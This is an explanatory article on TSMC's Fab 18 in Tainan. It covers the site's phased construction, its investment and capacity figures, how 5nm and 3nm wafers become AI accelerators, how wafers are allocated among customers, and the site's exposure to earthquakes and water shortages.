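# TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan: 5nm and 3nm production and the supply of AI chips

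## What Fab 18 is and how it was built, 2017 to 2026

Fab 18 is a complex of chip factories in the Southern Taiwan Science Park in Tainan. Its owner, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), began production there in 2020 and makes two generations of chips on the site, 5nm and 3nm. Most of the processors that now train and run AI models belong to those two generations.

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies, such as Apple, Nvidia and AMD. It prints a customer's design many times on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm (12 inches) across, which is then cut into individual chips, or dies. Foundries count capacity in wafers because the number of dies per wafer depends on the design. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and names such as 5nm and 3nm are labels, not measurements of the chip. Newer nodes make chips denser and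 more efficient. According to TSMC (2022), 3nm fits up to 1.6 times as much logic as 5nm in the same area and uses 30 to 35% less power at the same speed.

TSMC makes chips in cleanrooms, halls whose air contains almost no dust or other particles. It publishes very little about the output of individual sites, so cleanroom area is one of the few official measures of a site's size.

TSMC usually builds a site over several years, adding factory modules, or phases, on a large plot. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, explained in a 2018 conference report that each phase is what any other company would call a fab. "A new fab" can therefore mean a new complex or another phase of an existing one. TSMC uses the trademark GigaFab for sites that can process more than 100,000 wafers a month, and it has six of them, including Fab 18.

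### From the choice of Tainan to 3nm production

TSMC chose Tainan for its 3nm factory before it had broken ground on the 5nm one. On 29 September 2017 TSMC (2017) announced that the 3nm fab would go to the Tainan park, where it already had a cluster of plants and suppliers. It had planned to name a site in the first half of 2018. According to the Taipei Times, the early announcement ended months of speculation that TSMC might build in the United States instead, given Taiwan's shortages of electricity, water and land and its strict environmental rules. TSMC thanked the government for its commitments to resolve any issue with land, water, electricity or environmental protection, which can be read partly as a condition. In November Morris Chang, the company's founder and then its chairman, said he was confident that the government would settle all the water, power and land questions before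 construction began in 2020 (Lien and Shen, 2017, *TSMC 3nm fab construction to kick off in 2020, chairman says*).

TSMC built the 5nm factory first. Chang led the groundbreaking for phase 1 of Fab 18 on 26 January 2018, and TSMC (2018) set out a timetable for three phases. Phase 1 would be ready for equipment in the first quarter of 2019 and reach volume production in early 2020. Construction of phase 2 would start in the third quarter of 2018, with production in 2020. Construction of phase 3 would start in the third quarter of 2019, with production in 2021. TSMC also said it would build its 3nm facilities in the same park.

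TSMC met its most important target date by starting 5nm volume production in 2020, the year given in the Chinese version of its 2022 announcement, *台積公司舉辦 3奈米量產暨擴廠典禮 締造先進製程重要里程碑* (2022). The evidence that phase 3 opened on time is indirect. Zafar reported in *TSMC Shares Major EUV Chipmaking Lead and Plans For 2nm Production Plant* that Y.P. Chin, TSMC's head of operations, said at the company's 2021 technology symposium that 5nm capacity would double that year and that TSMC would add a phase 4 for 5nm. The doubling is consistent with phase 3 opening on time, but Chin did not break the figure down by phase.

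Meanwhile, Taiwan's Environmental Protection Administration accepted the environmental assessment required for the 3nm project on 19 December 2018, after concerns about the factory's sources of water and power, according to VSG's *TSMC Cleared to Build New 3 nm Manufacturing Factory in Southern Taiwan*. Construction began in late October 2019, slightly ahead of Chang's date, and TSMC held a beam-raising ceremony in November 2020. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Completes Its 3nm Multi-Billion Fab* still treated the building as a separate factory that would complement Fab 18 and Fab 14, an older TSMC complex in the same park. By the 2021 symposium, Chin was assigning 3nm production to phases 5 to 8 of Fab 18, so the 3nm fab TSMC had announced in 2017 had become half of an existing complex.

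In 2020 TSMC promised 3nm production for the second half of 2022, and it reported in its 2022 annual report that it had met this target. It held a ceremony on 29 December 2022 to celebrate 3nm production and the completion of the frame of phase 8, which was still under construction.

Phase 7's role is less clear. Chin had included it in the 3nm plan, but Nenni (2023), in *TSMC 2023 North America Technology Symposium Overview Part 5*, reported that TSMC named only phases 5, 6 and 8 as the base of 3nm production at that year's symposium. Phase 7 may have come into use after phase 8. *Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap*, an analyst newsletter article by Global Semi Research (2026) that draws on an expert interview, reported that phases 7 and 8 were still increasing output in January 2026. By June, Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) counted four 5nm phases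 and four 3nm phases at the site.

The table sets out the dates. A dash marks a gap in TSMC's announcements and in the reports of its symposiums.

| Phase | Node | Start of construction | Start of volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5nm | 26 January 2018 | 2020 |
| 2 | 5nm | Plan: third quarter of 2018 | Plan: 2020 |
| 3 | 5nm | Plan: third quarter of 2019 | Plan: 2021 |
| 4 | 5nm | – (still a plan at the 2021 symposium) | – |
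| 5 and 6 | 3nm | Late October 2019 for the 3nm project as a whole | Second half of 2022 for 3nm as a whole |
| 7 | 3nm | – | – (output still rising in January 2026, by an outside estimate) |
| 8 | 3nm | – (topping-out on 29 December 2022) | – (output still rising in January 2026, by an outside estimate) |

### The size of the site

The 2018 plan was for 42 hectares of land, 950,000 square metres of floor space and over 160,000 square metres of cleanroom. TSMC expected the three phases to process more than one million wafers a year in total, or about 28,000 a month per phase. In December 2022 it gave a cleanroom area of 58,000 square metres for each of phases 1 to 8, roughly double that of a standard logic fab. Three phases of that size would total 174,000 square metres, which is roughly consistent with the 2018 plan.

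At 58,000 square metres each, the eight phases have 464,000 square metres of cleanroom. That is about 46 hectares, more than the entire 2018 plot, so the 42-hectare figure quoted for today's site almost certainly covers only the 5nm half. Mark Liu, who had succeeded Chang as chairman, said at the 2020 ceremony that the 3nm factory stood on about 35 hectares and had over 160,000 square metres of cleanroom (Taiwan News, *TSMC's 3 nm plant in southern Taiwan reaches construction milestone*, 2020). If the two plots do not overlap, the eight phases cover some 77 hectares. Liu's cleanroom figure is closer to three phases (174,000 square metres) than to four (232,000), so TSMC may have settled on the fourth 3nm phase only between that ceremony and the 2021 symposium.

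### What the NT$1.86 trillion pays for

At the groundbreaking in 2018, Chang put total investment in Fab 18 at over NT$500 billion. Chang also gave a figure of about NT$700 billion for 5nm technology as a whole. In December 2022 TSMC raised the total for Fab 18 to over NT$1.86 trillion (US$60.5 billion). Wang, in *TSMC to invest US$60bn in Tainan*, compared that with the NT$700 billion, but the comparable figure is the NT$500 billion, which means the total grew nearly fourfold in five years.

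Much of the growth comes from adding factories. The NT$500 billion covered three 5nm phases, and a separate 2018 estimate put the 3nm project at US$19.5 billion, or about NT$600 billion. (VSG's article has "million", evidently a mistake.) Together they total NT$1.1 trillion. That leaves about NT$760 billion for later additions and higher costs, for which TSMC has published no breakdown. The average cost per phase rose 40%, from about NT$167 billion in the 2018 plan to about NT$233 billion in 2022. Adding phases cannot by itself explain that rise, but a shift to more expensive 3nm equipment might.

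All of this assumes that the NT$1.86 trillion was for Fab 18 alone, but accounts conflict. TSMC's English release assigned the sum to Fab 18 and its Chinese release assigned it to the whole Fab 18 site, which makes a translation error unlikely. But 林, who covered Liu's speech at the same ceremony for the financial news site Anue, reported that Liu gave the same sum as TSMC's total investment in the Tainan park, where the company also runs Fab 6 and Fab 14. 黃 (2026) reported in *台積電宣布臺南再蓋新廠 南市府：積極協助行政程序* that in October 2026 the head of Tainan's economic development bureau also used the figure for all 20 wafer and packaging plants that TSMC has completed in the park.

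The job figures help a little. In its release, TSMC gave a figure of over 11,300 direct jobs alongside the investment, and the city now gives the same number for the whole park. That is far too low for the park, where TSMC already employed more than 10,000 people in January 2018, before Fab 18 existed, and about 15,000 by late 2020. It is plausible as the number of jobs that Fab 18 would create. 林 has 13,000 direct jobs, which is probably a mishearing of 11,300 (in Chinese, 1.3 and 1.13 ten-thousands) rather than a separate, wider count. Liu also said in the same report that these jobs would bring 6.7 times as many others, or 75,000, and 75,000 divided by 6.7 is about 11,200.

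So the jobs almost certainly belong to Fab 18, and the sum reported with them probably does too. The chairman, speaking in Tainan, may well have said "Tainan" to mean the largest site there, and the city office may have reused an old press release. TSMC could still have attributed a park-wide sum to Fab 18 alone in its release. In that case, Fab 18's share is smaller by an unknown amount, and the rise per phase is less than 40%, or there was no rise.

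Either way, the figure is a planned total from 2022 and does not show how much TSMC has spent. The city used the same figure in 2026 without updating it, so it cannot include any factory that TSMC decided on after the 2022 plan.

### The new Tainan fabs of 2026

On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on 16 April, chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei announced a new 3nm fab in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2027. On 15 October he announced another, planned for the first half of 2028. Neither TSMC nor the city has disclosed the second fab's cost or wafer capacity, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026).

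Neither would exist if TSMC had followed its usual practice. Wei told analysts in April that the company historically adds no capacity to a node once that node has reached its target. One reason is that TSMC reserves its land in Taiwan first for the newest node, which by 2026 was 2nm, because the factories that bring up a new process need to work closely with the research engineers. There is probably also a financial reason, although Wei did not give it. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, said on the same call that margins on a node generally become very high once its equipment is fully depreciated. Adding new machines delays that point, and customers may move to the next node before TSMC has recovered the cost of the machines.

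Wei justified the exception by citing AI. Demand for 3nm chips had exceeded the target, and TSMC expected it to last for years, with orders for AI processors and the base layer of the memory stacks beside them, as well as chips for phones and cars. The first new fab is due to open more than four years after 3nm production began. In the meantime, TSMC is converting some of its 5nm equipment to 3nm. In July, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei listed the new fab with 3nm fabs in Arizona and Japan and said that the company was building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years.

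Analysts tend to call the two new 3nm fabs phases 9 and 10 of Fab 18, but TSMC has not publicly done so. Wei placed the first in the company's "GIGAFAB cluster in Tainan Science Park" in April and only in Taiwan in July, both times without a phase number. The cluster contains two GigaFabs, Fab 14 and Fab 18, so the phrase does not show which one the new fab belongs to. The numbering appears in the January newsletter from Global Semi Research, which expected phase 9 to start production in late spring 2027 at the earliest and phase 10, next door, in 2028. Those dates match what Wei announced months later, which supports the newsletter's source. However, the newsletter counts all eight existing phases towards 3nm capacity, although half of them were built for 5nm, and in June Tom's Hardware listed no new phase of Fab 18 among the fabs TSMC had under construction. The history of the 2017 project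 suggests that TSMC may well end up numbering the new buildings as phases. Until it does, its published figures for Fab 18's floor area, jobs and investment cover only the eight existing phases.

A third project, for 2nm chips, is separate from Fab 18 and is on city-owned land in Tainan's Anding district. In February, TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds up Expansion in Taiwan* (2026), citing the Liberty Times, reported that construction could start as early as May if the first phase passed its environmental review in April. According to the city's account, as reported by 黃, TSMC's construction team visited the mayor at the end of 2025, and the city was confident that it could hand over the land within three months because it had already planned and zoned the area for industry. TSMC and the city signed a contract in June 2026 that gives TSMC the right to build while the city keeps the land. Construction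 has since begun, and it is TSMC's first on land owned by a local government.

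## From 5nm and 3nm wafers to AI accelerators

A wafer enters Fab 18 as a polished disc of bare silicon. It leaves months later carrying dozens of large AI processors or hundreds of phone chips, each with billions of transistors under more than a dozen layers of wiring.

Most of the work in between is a cycle that the fab repeats layer after layer. A deposition machine coats the wafer with a thin film. Another machine spreads a light-sensitive resist over the film, and a lithography scanner projects a pattern from a plate called a mask onto the resist. A developing fluid washes away the resist where the light struck it, an etching machine cuts into the bare film, and a cleaning step strips off the remaining resist. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, fill the etched trenches with metal and polish the surface flat.

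The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Older scanners use 193-nanometre light, so a fab has to expose and etch the same layer several times to draw equally fine lines with them. EUV scanners are scarce and very expensive, so fabs use the older ones for coarser layers, including much of the upper wiring.

At these nodes, processing a wafer takes more than a thousand steps and typically three to four months. TSMC then tests each die with fine probes to find out which ones work. Packaging and final testing add more weeks, so a decision to start more wafers takes about half a year to increase the supply of chips to data centres. For example, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected TSMC to start wafers for Amazon's Trainium3 early in 2026 and output to climb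 steeply only in the second half of the year.

Wafers for accelerators go on to a packaging plant for CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). This process puts the processor dies next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed them data. Both sit on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring, which sits on a larger substrate that connects to the circuit board. According to TSMC's annual report for 2025, the interposer is silicon in CoWoS-S and a set of wiring layers in CoWoS-R. CoWoS-L combines such layers with small pieces of silicon that carry the densest connections. Engineers measure interposers in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a scanner can expose at once, about 858 square millimetres. TSMC has made 3.5-reticle CoWoS-L packages since 2024 and planned to finish qualifying a 5.5-reticle version in 2026.

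### What 3nm adds and which chips use it

TSMC's figures for the gains from 5nm to 3nm are best cases, and the 1.6-fold density increase applies only to logic. On-chip memory cells barely shrank between the two nodes, and they take up much of an accelerator's area, so the density of a whole accelerator increases less.

The first version of 3nm, N3B, was also disappointing. According to Chiam and colleagues, it had yield problems and cost too much for the density it added, and wider adoption came with N3E, which needs far fewer EUV layers. By 2025, TSMC had N3E, N3P and the high-performance N3X in volume production, alongside several versions of 5nm and 4nm.

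The table gives the node of the main products and the company or analysts behind each attribution.

| Product | Node | Who gives the node |
|---|---|---|
| Apple A14 to A16, M1 and M2 | N5 family | Apple |
| Apple A17 to A19, M3 to M5 | N3 family | Apple |
| Nvidia Hopper | N5 family (4N) | Nvidia |
| Nvidia Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra | N5 family (4NP) | Nvidia |
| Nvidia Rubin | N3 family (N3P) | Chiam and colleagues |
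| AMD MI300 | 5nm compute dies, 6nm I/O dies | AMD |
| AMD MI350 | 3nm compute dies, 6nm I/O dies | AMD |
| AMD MI400 | 2nm compute dies, 3nm supporting dies | Chiam and colleagues |
| Google TPU v7 | N3 family (N3E) | Chiam and colleagues |
| Amazon Trainium3 | N3 family (N3P) | Amazon for 3nm, Chiam and colleagues for N3P |

Some trade reports put Blackwell Ultra on 3nm. That is wrong: Nvidia specifies 4NP for it, the same process as for the original Blackwell.

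These attributions identify the process node but not the factory. Any 3nm chip on sale in 2026 almost certainly comes from Fab 18, because TSMC's other 3nm fabs have not opened yet. The factory is less certain for the N5 family, which includes 4nm chips that TSMC also makes in Arizona. The MI400 depends on more than one site, because its compute dies are 2nm and TSMC makes 2nm wafers in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, not at Fab 18.

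### How many 3nm wafers TSMC can make

TSMC does not publish its 3nm capacity, and outside estimates for 2026 run from about 130,000 wafers a month at the start of the year to 180,000 near its end. According to a Commercial Times report cited in TrendForce's *TSMC’s 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026), the investment firm Wedbush estimated 150,000 wafers a month for the first half and expected 180,000 early in the fourth quarter. TechNode reported 160,000 to 175,000 for the second quarter, citing supply-chain sources via the Chinese site Icsmart.

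The figures conflict less than they seem to. If capacity was 130,000 in the first quarter and 167,500 in the second (the middle of Icsmart's range), the average for the half-year is about 149,000, almost exactly Wedbush's number. But a rise of nearly 30% in one quarter would be very fast, so part of the difference probably comes from what each source counts. Wedbush counts wafer starts, the wafers that enter production, while Icsmart counts capacity, which can include equipment that is not yet running at its full rate. Neither report explains how it counts converted 5nm equipment or wafers partly processed in another fab.

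As a rough check, TSMC originally planned for each phase of Fab 18 to make 28,000 wafers a month, so four 3nm phases would make 112,000. TSMC may have fitted more equipment into the later phases or run it harder, but the gap between 112,000 and 180,000 suggests that former 5nm equipment provides a good part of the 3nm output.

### Converting 5nm equipment

Converting 5nm capacity to 3nm is practical because the two nodes are closely related. Both use FinFETs, transistors whose channel stands up from the silicon like a fin, whereas 2nm uses a different structure. Many of the same machines can therefore be used for either node, though engineers have to change the settings, run test wafers and add machines for the steps where 3nm needs more of them. Conversion is also easier because the 5nm and 3nm phases share a site.

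Conversion is attractive because it uses existing cleanrooms, which makes it faster than building a new fab. Chiam and colleagues argue that TSMC is short of cleanroom space and will be unable for two years to add enough capacity to meet demand. Wei said in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output.

Converting 5nm capacity to 3nm reduces 5nm output, and TSMC has not disclosed by how much. It probably loses more than one 5nm wafer for every 3nm wafer it gains, because a 3nm wafer generally goes through more steps and so occupies the equipment for longer. The loss also matters for AI, because Blackwell belongs to the N5 family, and Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell than Rubin processors in 2026. If TSMC converted too fast, it would increase the supply of next-generation accelerators but reduce the supply of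 the ones that customers are still installing.

TSMC recovers some of the loss by sharing work between fabs. Wei described this in April only as flexible support among the 7nm, 5nm and 3nm nodes. Chiam and colleagues reported that TSMC moves certain process layers to other fabs to free up 3nm capacity. They did not say which layers, but the coarser upper wiring is most likely, since older scanners can print it. A wafer could then get its transistors and finest wiring in a 3nm phase and go to an older line for the rest. Chiam and colleagues expected such measures to let 3nm lines run at more than 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026.

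### How many GPUs come out of a wafer

A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

N = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die. The second subtracts the dies that the curved edge cuts off. For a wafer of 300 mm and a die of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that a scanner can expose, the terms are 88.4 and 23.6. That leaves 64 candidates.

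Not all the dies on a wafer work. The simplest model assumes that defects are scattered at random, which makes the share of flawless dies e^(−DS), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and S is the area of the die. A 60% yield for an 800 square millimetre die corresponds to about 0.064 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, 94% of 100 square millimetre phone chips would be flawless, and a wafer would produce about 600 flawless chips. Designers of large accelerators reduce the loss by including spare cores, so they can switch off a faulty one and still sell the die.

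If 60% of the large dies are usable and each GPU needs two, as Blackwell and Rubin do, one wafer yields 19.2 GPUs. According to press reports, Nvidia sought an extra 35,000 wafers a month from TSMC at 3nm, which would make about 670,000 GPUs a month. Each change of ten percentage points in yield would raise or lower that monthly output by 112,000 GPUs.

| Usable dies | GPUs per wafer | GPUs a month from 35,000 wafers |
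|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12.8 | 448,000 |
| 50% | 16.0 | 560,000 |
| 60% | 19.2 | 672,000 |
| 70% | 22.4 | 784,000 |
| 80% | 25.6 | 896,000 |

The calculation leaves out the GPU's separate I/O dies, the CPUs that accompany it and any losses in packaging. These omissions could be large. Chiam and colleagues estimated that TSMC could make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs if it switched a quarter of the year's 437,000 smartphone wafers to accelerators. That is 6.4 GPUs per wafer, a third of the figure above. At that rate, 35,000 wafers would be enough for about 225,000 GPUs.

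They gave no reason for the low ratio. Yield would have to be about 20% to explain it alone, which is implausible for a process TSMC has run in volume since 2022. More likely, they counted all the 3nm silicon that a Rubin system needs, since they list the Vera CPU, the switch chips that link the GPUs and some of the optical networking chips as 3nm products. So 670,000 is best read as an upper limit for the GPU dies alone, and the same wafers could probably supply far fewer complete systems.

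### Who gets the scarce wafers

Until 2026 most 3nm wafers went into phones and personal computers. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would account for just under 60% of 3nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting accelerators, the CPUs that run beside them and networking chips. These estimates come from SemiAnalysis's model of orders and capacity, and the 2027 figure depends on product schedules that could still slip. The shift toward AI is less doubtful, because all the main accelerator families are moving to 3nm at about the same time.

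Phone makers' 437,000 wafers would be about a quarter of 3nm output in 2026 if TSMC averages 150,000 a month. They are giving up 3nm capacity to AI chips, partly because they had already planned to move their best processors to 2nm. Chiam and colleagues think the shortage is hastening that move. They also expected higher memory prices to make phones more expensive, reduce sales and free wafers for AI chips. Wei said in April that the phone and PC markets had softened a little, but that high-end phones were doing better than the rest. Those are the phones that use 3nm chips, so a fall in total phone sales may free fewer 3nm wafers than the size of the fall suggests.

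Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a kingmaker that gives AI customers clear priority, but Wei said on TSMC's April call, "We do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers." Still, a company that cannot fill every order needs a rule for dividing its output, and even one that applies equally to everyone will suit some customers better than others.

Wei described part of TSMC's rule in July. Customers' forecasts are sincere but add up to more demand than TSMC believes in ("all the truth together is not a truth"), so it makes its own estimate. It also checks the progress of data centres so that its chips don't end up in storage. This check helps customers whose buyers have buildings and power ready, mainly the large cloud companies. Wei added that TSMC works with customers to keep CPUs, GPUs and custom accelerators in balance, since a data centre needs more than one kind of chip.

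In *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, Chen (2026) cited supply-chain sources in September as saying that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity. Chen also reported that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, was getting more 3nm wafers as Amazon expanded its range of AI chips.

TSMC relies little on price to ration its wafers. TechNode's sources expected it to raise 3nm prices by up to 15% in the second half of 2026, after an earlier increase. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive it. One analyst on the same call assumed that demand for 3nm and newer nodes exceeded supply by 30 to 50%. Wei declined to give a number but called the gap very big. A 15% increase is unlikely to close a gap that large, especially when the cloud companies are so eager to buy.

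TSMC may nonetheless be asserting its bargaining power more openly. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, wrote that supply-chain sources heard this change in the October earnings call. According to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*, Wei stressed that wafer prices depend on where TSMC makes the wafer and with which technology.

TSMC said in October that it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. But Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC kept expanding, according to 郑 (2026) in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

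### When packaging or memory sets the limit

Extra wafers become extra accelerators only with enough packaging and memory, and the 670,000 GPUs in the example would need a lot of both. For interposers of 3.5 reticles, or about 3,000 square millimetres, the same formula gives 11 interposers per wafer. Packaging plants would then have to process about 61,000 wafers a month to match 35,000 wafers of GPU dies. The formula is rough for such large pieces, but even at 15 interposers per wafer, the plants would have to process about 45,000 wafers a month.

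In March, Chiam and colleagues considered 3nm wafers the main bottleneck and thought that CoWoS was easing. They argued that TSMC had no reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafer supply could fill. Conditions may have changed by July, when Wei said packaging was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth". Chen still found CoWoS in short supply in September. Wei is better placed to know about TSMC's plants and spoke more recently than Chiam and colleagues, so packaging was probably holding back at least some accelerators by the middle of 2026. TSMC was short of wafers at the same time, and testing machines were scarce too. Phone and PC chips compete with accelerators for 3nm wafers but don't use CoWoS.

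Packaging is the easier shortage to relieve, because other companies can do some of the work. Chiam and colleagues name two packaging contractors, ASE and Amkor, as well as Intel, whose competing EMIB method Amazon and Google are adopting to different degrees. Wei welcomed the competition in July because customers who can package more chips elsewhere can buy more wafers from TSMC.

The supply of memory is harder to expand. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4. Ordinary memory has also become so expensive that its makers can earn at least as much from it as from HBM, so they have less reason to switch. Accelerators are also using more HBM per chip. Rubin carries 50% more than the original Blackwell, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, will carry about four times as much as Rubin. If phone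 makers did give up a large share of their 3nm wafers, Chiam and colleagues expected accelerator designers to run short of HBM next. Making more HBM would also use some of Fab 18's wafers, since TSMC counts the base dies of HBM stacks among the products that need 3nm.

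## Earthquakes, water and electricity: what can interrupt production

Fab 18 runs day and night, so when it stops, TSMC can lose both production time and the wafers already in process. Each wafer takes three to four months to process, so at the originally planned 28,000 wafers a month per phase, eight phases would hold between 670,000 and 900,000 unfinished wafers at any time.

### Earthquakes

An earthquake can ruin wafers without damaging the building. Between steps, wafers wait in boxes on tall automated racks, and strong shaking can throw full boxes to the floor. Yen-Po Wang, a civil engineer at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University (NYCU), estimated that falling boxes caused 60 to 70% of the losses in the 2016 earthquake (NYCU, 2024). Vertical furnaces heat wafers in batches inside quartz tubes, and if the quartz breaks, the fragments can spoil the whole batch. Cleanroom ceilings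 hang from the structure and swing out of step with it, so they can push the overhead crane rails out of place or collapse and contaminate the room.

Lithography scanners must align each layer with the ones below it to within a few nanometres. After strong shaking, engineers have to recalibrate the scanners and run test wafers before production can restart. Wafers that were partway through an exposure or a timed chemical step often cannot be saved.

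Fab 18's hardest test so far was probably the magnitude 6.4 earthquake that struck near Chiayi, north of Tainan, just after midnight on 21 January 2025. Instruments in the Tainan park measured a ground acceleration of 84.9 Gal, about 9% of gravity, according to the trade newspaper DIGITIMES. Water and power were normal, and TSMC told DCD, a data-centre news site, that it had immediately evacuated some of its factories in southern and central Taiwan and accounted for all staff by about 1 a.m.

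Fab 18 was fully running again by 23 January, according to a Liberty Times report cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expects Fab 18 Recovery by Jan. 23* (2025). Fab 14, the older complex in the same park, still had no date for a full recovery. The newspaper's supply-chain sources estimated that the earthquake had affected 30 to 40% of the equipment at Fab 18 and damaged 25,000 to 30,000 wafers there. They estimated that it had affected about half the equipment at Fab 14 and damaged more than 30,000 wafers there.

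These numbers are uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* gave only 10,000 to 20,000 for the Tainan fabs combined, and TSMC did not publish a count. If the Liberty Times was right, Fab 18 lost roughly 3 to 4.5% of its unfinished wafers, equal to three to four days of output at the planned rate.

TSMC (2025) estimated that the earthquake and its aftershocks cost it about NT$5.3 billion across all its fabs, after insurance. It also warned that quarterly revenue would be near the lower end of its forecast of US$25 billion to US$25.8 billion. TSMC (2025) later reported revenue of US$25.53 billion, slightly above the middle of that range, so a fast recovery or other sales made up for much of the expected shortfall.

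The Tainan earthquake of 6 February 2016, also magnitude 6.4, struck before Fab 18 existed. That day TSMC (2016) expected to restore more than 95% of its tools within two to three days. Eleven days later TSMC (2016) announced that deliveries from Fab 14A would be 10 to 50 days late and that about 100,000 wafers would be delayed until the next quarter. Deliveries from Fab 6, which makes smaller 8-inch wafers, would be 5 to 20 days late. Fab 14B, the newer part of Fab 14, had almost no delay.

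The 2016 correction is a reason to be cautious about Fab 18's recovery in 2025, because a fab can resume production while some of its tools are still down and its deliveries are weeks late.

The two earthquakes reduced TSMC's gross profit by similar amounts, about US$135 million for the first and US$153 million for the second. The first cut quarterly gross margin by 2.2 percentage points, according to TSMC (2016), and the second by only 0.6, according to TSMC's *TSM Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), but TSMC's revenue had quadrupled in between. Protection may still have improved, since by 2025 TSMC had far more equipment in Tainan and was making much more valuable wafers there.

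TSMC's *Earthquake Continuity Plans Surpassing Legal Requirements* lists the measures the company had adopted before designing Fab 18. They include dampers, which reduce a building's response to an earthquake by 15 to 20%, and floating piles under new Tainan fabs, which reduce the shaking inside by 25%. TSMC also put furnaces on isolation platforms and set up an early-warning system. After the 2016 earthquake, it added stoppers to keep storage racks from sliding and braces to strengthen the ceilings.

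Fab 18's quick restart and Fab 14B's short delays suggest that newer buildings withstand earthquakes better. NYCU also reports that dampers on storage racks kept wafer boxes in place during the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2024, although NYCU's own engineers helped to develop the dampers. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC had 70% of its equipment running again within 10 hours of that earthquake, and Fortune (2024) reports that its EUV scanners were unharmed. The earthquake cost TSMC about NT$3 billion.

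The 2024 earthquake was centred near Hualien, on the other side of the island from Fab 18. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Yilan, in the north-east, did not affect production in Tainan in December 2025, according to TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025). For Fab 18, a moderate earthquake nearby can be worse than a larger one far away. No earthquake has yet tested how the site would cope with much stronger shaking than in January 2025.

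The effect of an earthquake on chip supply also depends on when it happens. TrendForce expected little disruption in 2025, partly because customers were mostly using advanced wafers to build up stocks. The same earthquake in 2026, with 3nm lines full, would delay more chips because TSMC would have almost no spare capacity to remake lost wafers.

### Water

Fabs rinse wafers with ultrapure water after many of the cleaning, etching and polishing steps. The water must be almost free of particles, salts and organic matter, because any residue can cause defects. Fabs also need water for cooling towers and for the scrubbers that clean exhaust gases, but this water can be less pure. According to TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report*, its fabs used 122.3 litres for each patterned layer on a 12-inch wafer in 2025, excluding new fabs that were still starting up. At that rate, a wafer with 80 layers would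 need almost 10,000 litres.

TSMC does not publish Fab 18's own water use. Its Tainan fabs together use 120,000 cubic metres a day, or 12.4% of the region's supply, from reservoirs that depend on early-summer rains and typhoons. The government made promises on water in 2017, but they could not end the reservoirs' dependence on this rain.

In 2020 those rains were poor and no typhoon reached Taiwan. The spring of 2021 was the driest on record, and the west of the island had its worst drought since 1947, according to the Control Yuan (2022), the government's watchdog. Authorities reduced water pressure in some areas and rationed water in others. Farmers left fields fallow, and some businesses closed. From April, Miaoli and Taichung had tap water only five days a week.

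Tainan avoided rationing that severe, and TSMC kept its fabs running while farmers and households gave up water. In September the Taipei Times (2021) reported that TSMC was preparing water trucks for future shortages and recycling more of its wastewater. TSMC estimated that a once-in-a-decade drought could reduce its annual revenue by 0.7 to 1.1%. On its 2025 revenue, that would be NT$27 billion to NT$42 billion.

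Taiwan had another dry spell in 2026. In March, the authorities issued a water alert for Taichung in what TVBS News' *Taiwan is running out of water and chips may be next* (2026) called the driest conditions in 75 years. Official figures for June show no sign of a severe shortage in Tainan. The area used 988,000 cubic metres a day that month, according to the Water Resources Agency (2026), slightly more than the regional supply TSMC gives in its report.

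Reclaimed water is the main protection against a longer drought, because factories and households produce wastewater even when it does not rain. TSMC's reclaimed water plant in the Tainan park uses bacteria, chemical treatment and sand filters, among other steps, to turn mixed wastewater from the park's factories into water that is close to ultrapure. The engineering company CTCI paid for the plant and will run it for 20 years, while TSMC pays only for the water, as three CTCI engineers explain in *中鼎長期深耕水處理領域 打造多元水資源典範* (李, 蘇 and 黃, 2026).

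TSMC's own water plant can supply 20,000 cubic metres a day. Reclaimed household wastewater from two city plants, Yongkang and Anping, brings the total to 67,000. Expansion of TSMC's plant is behind schedule. In 2022 Anue reported that TSMC planned to reach 36,000 by 2026, but the company now expects 30,000 by 2028.

In December 2022 TSMC said that Fab 18 would use the plant to help reach a company target of 60% reclaimed water by 2030. In 2025, the latest year reported, the share at its Taiwan fabs was 18%, up from 17% in 2024. To reach 60% on time, TSMC would have to add more than eight percentage points a year. Tainan is ahead of the average. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC said that reclaimed water had reduced city water use by 31%, apparently at its Tainan fabs.

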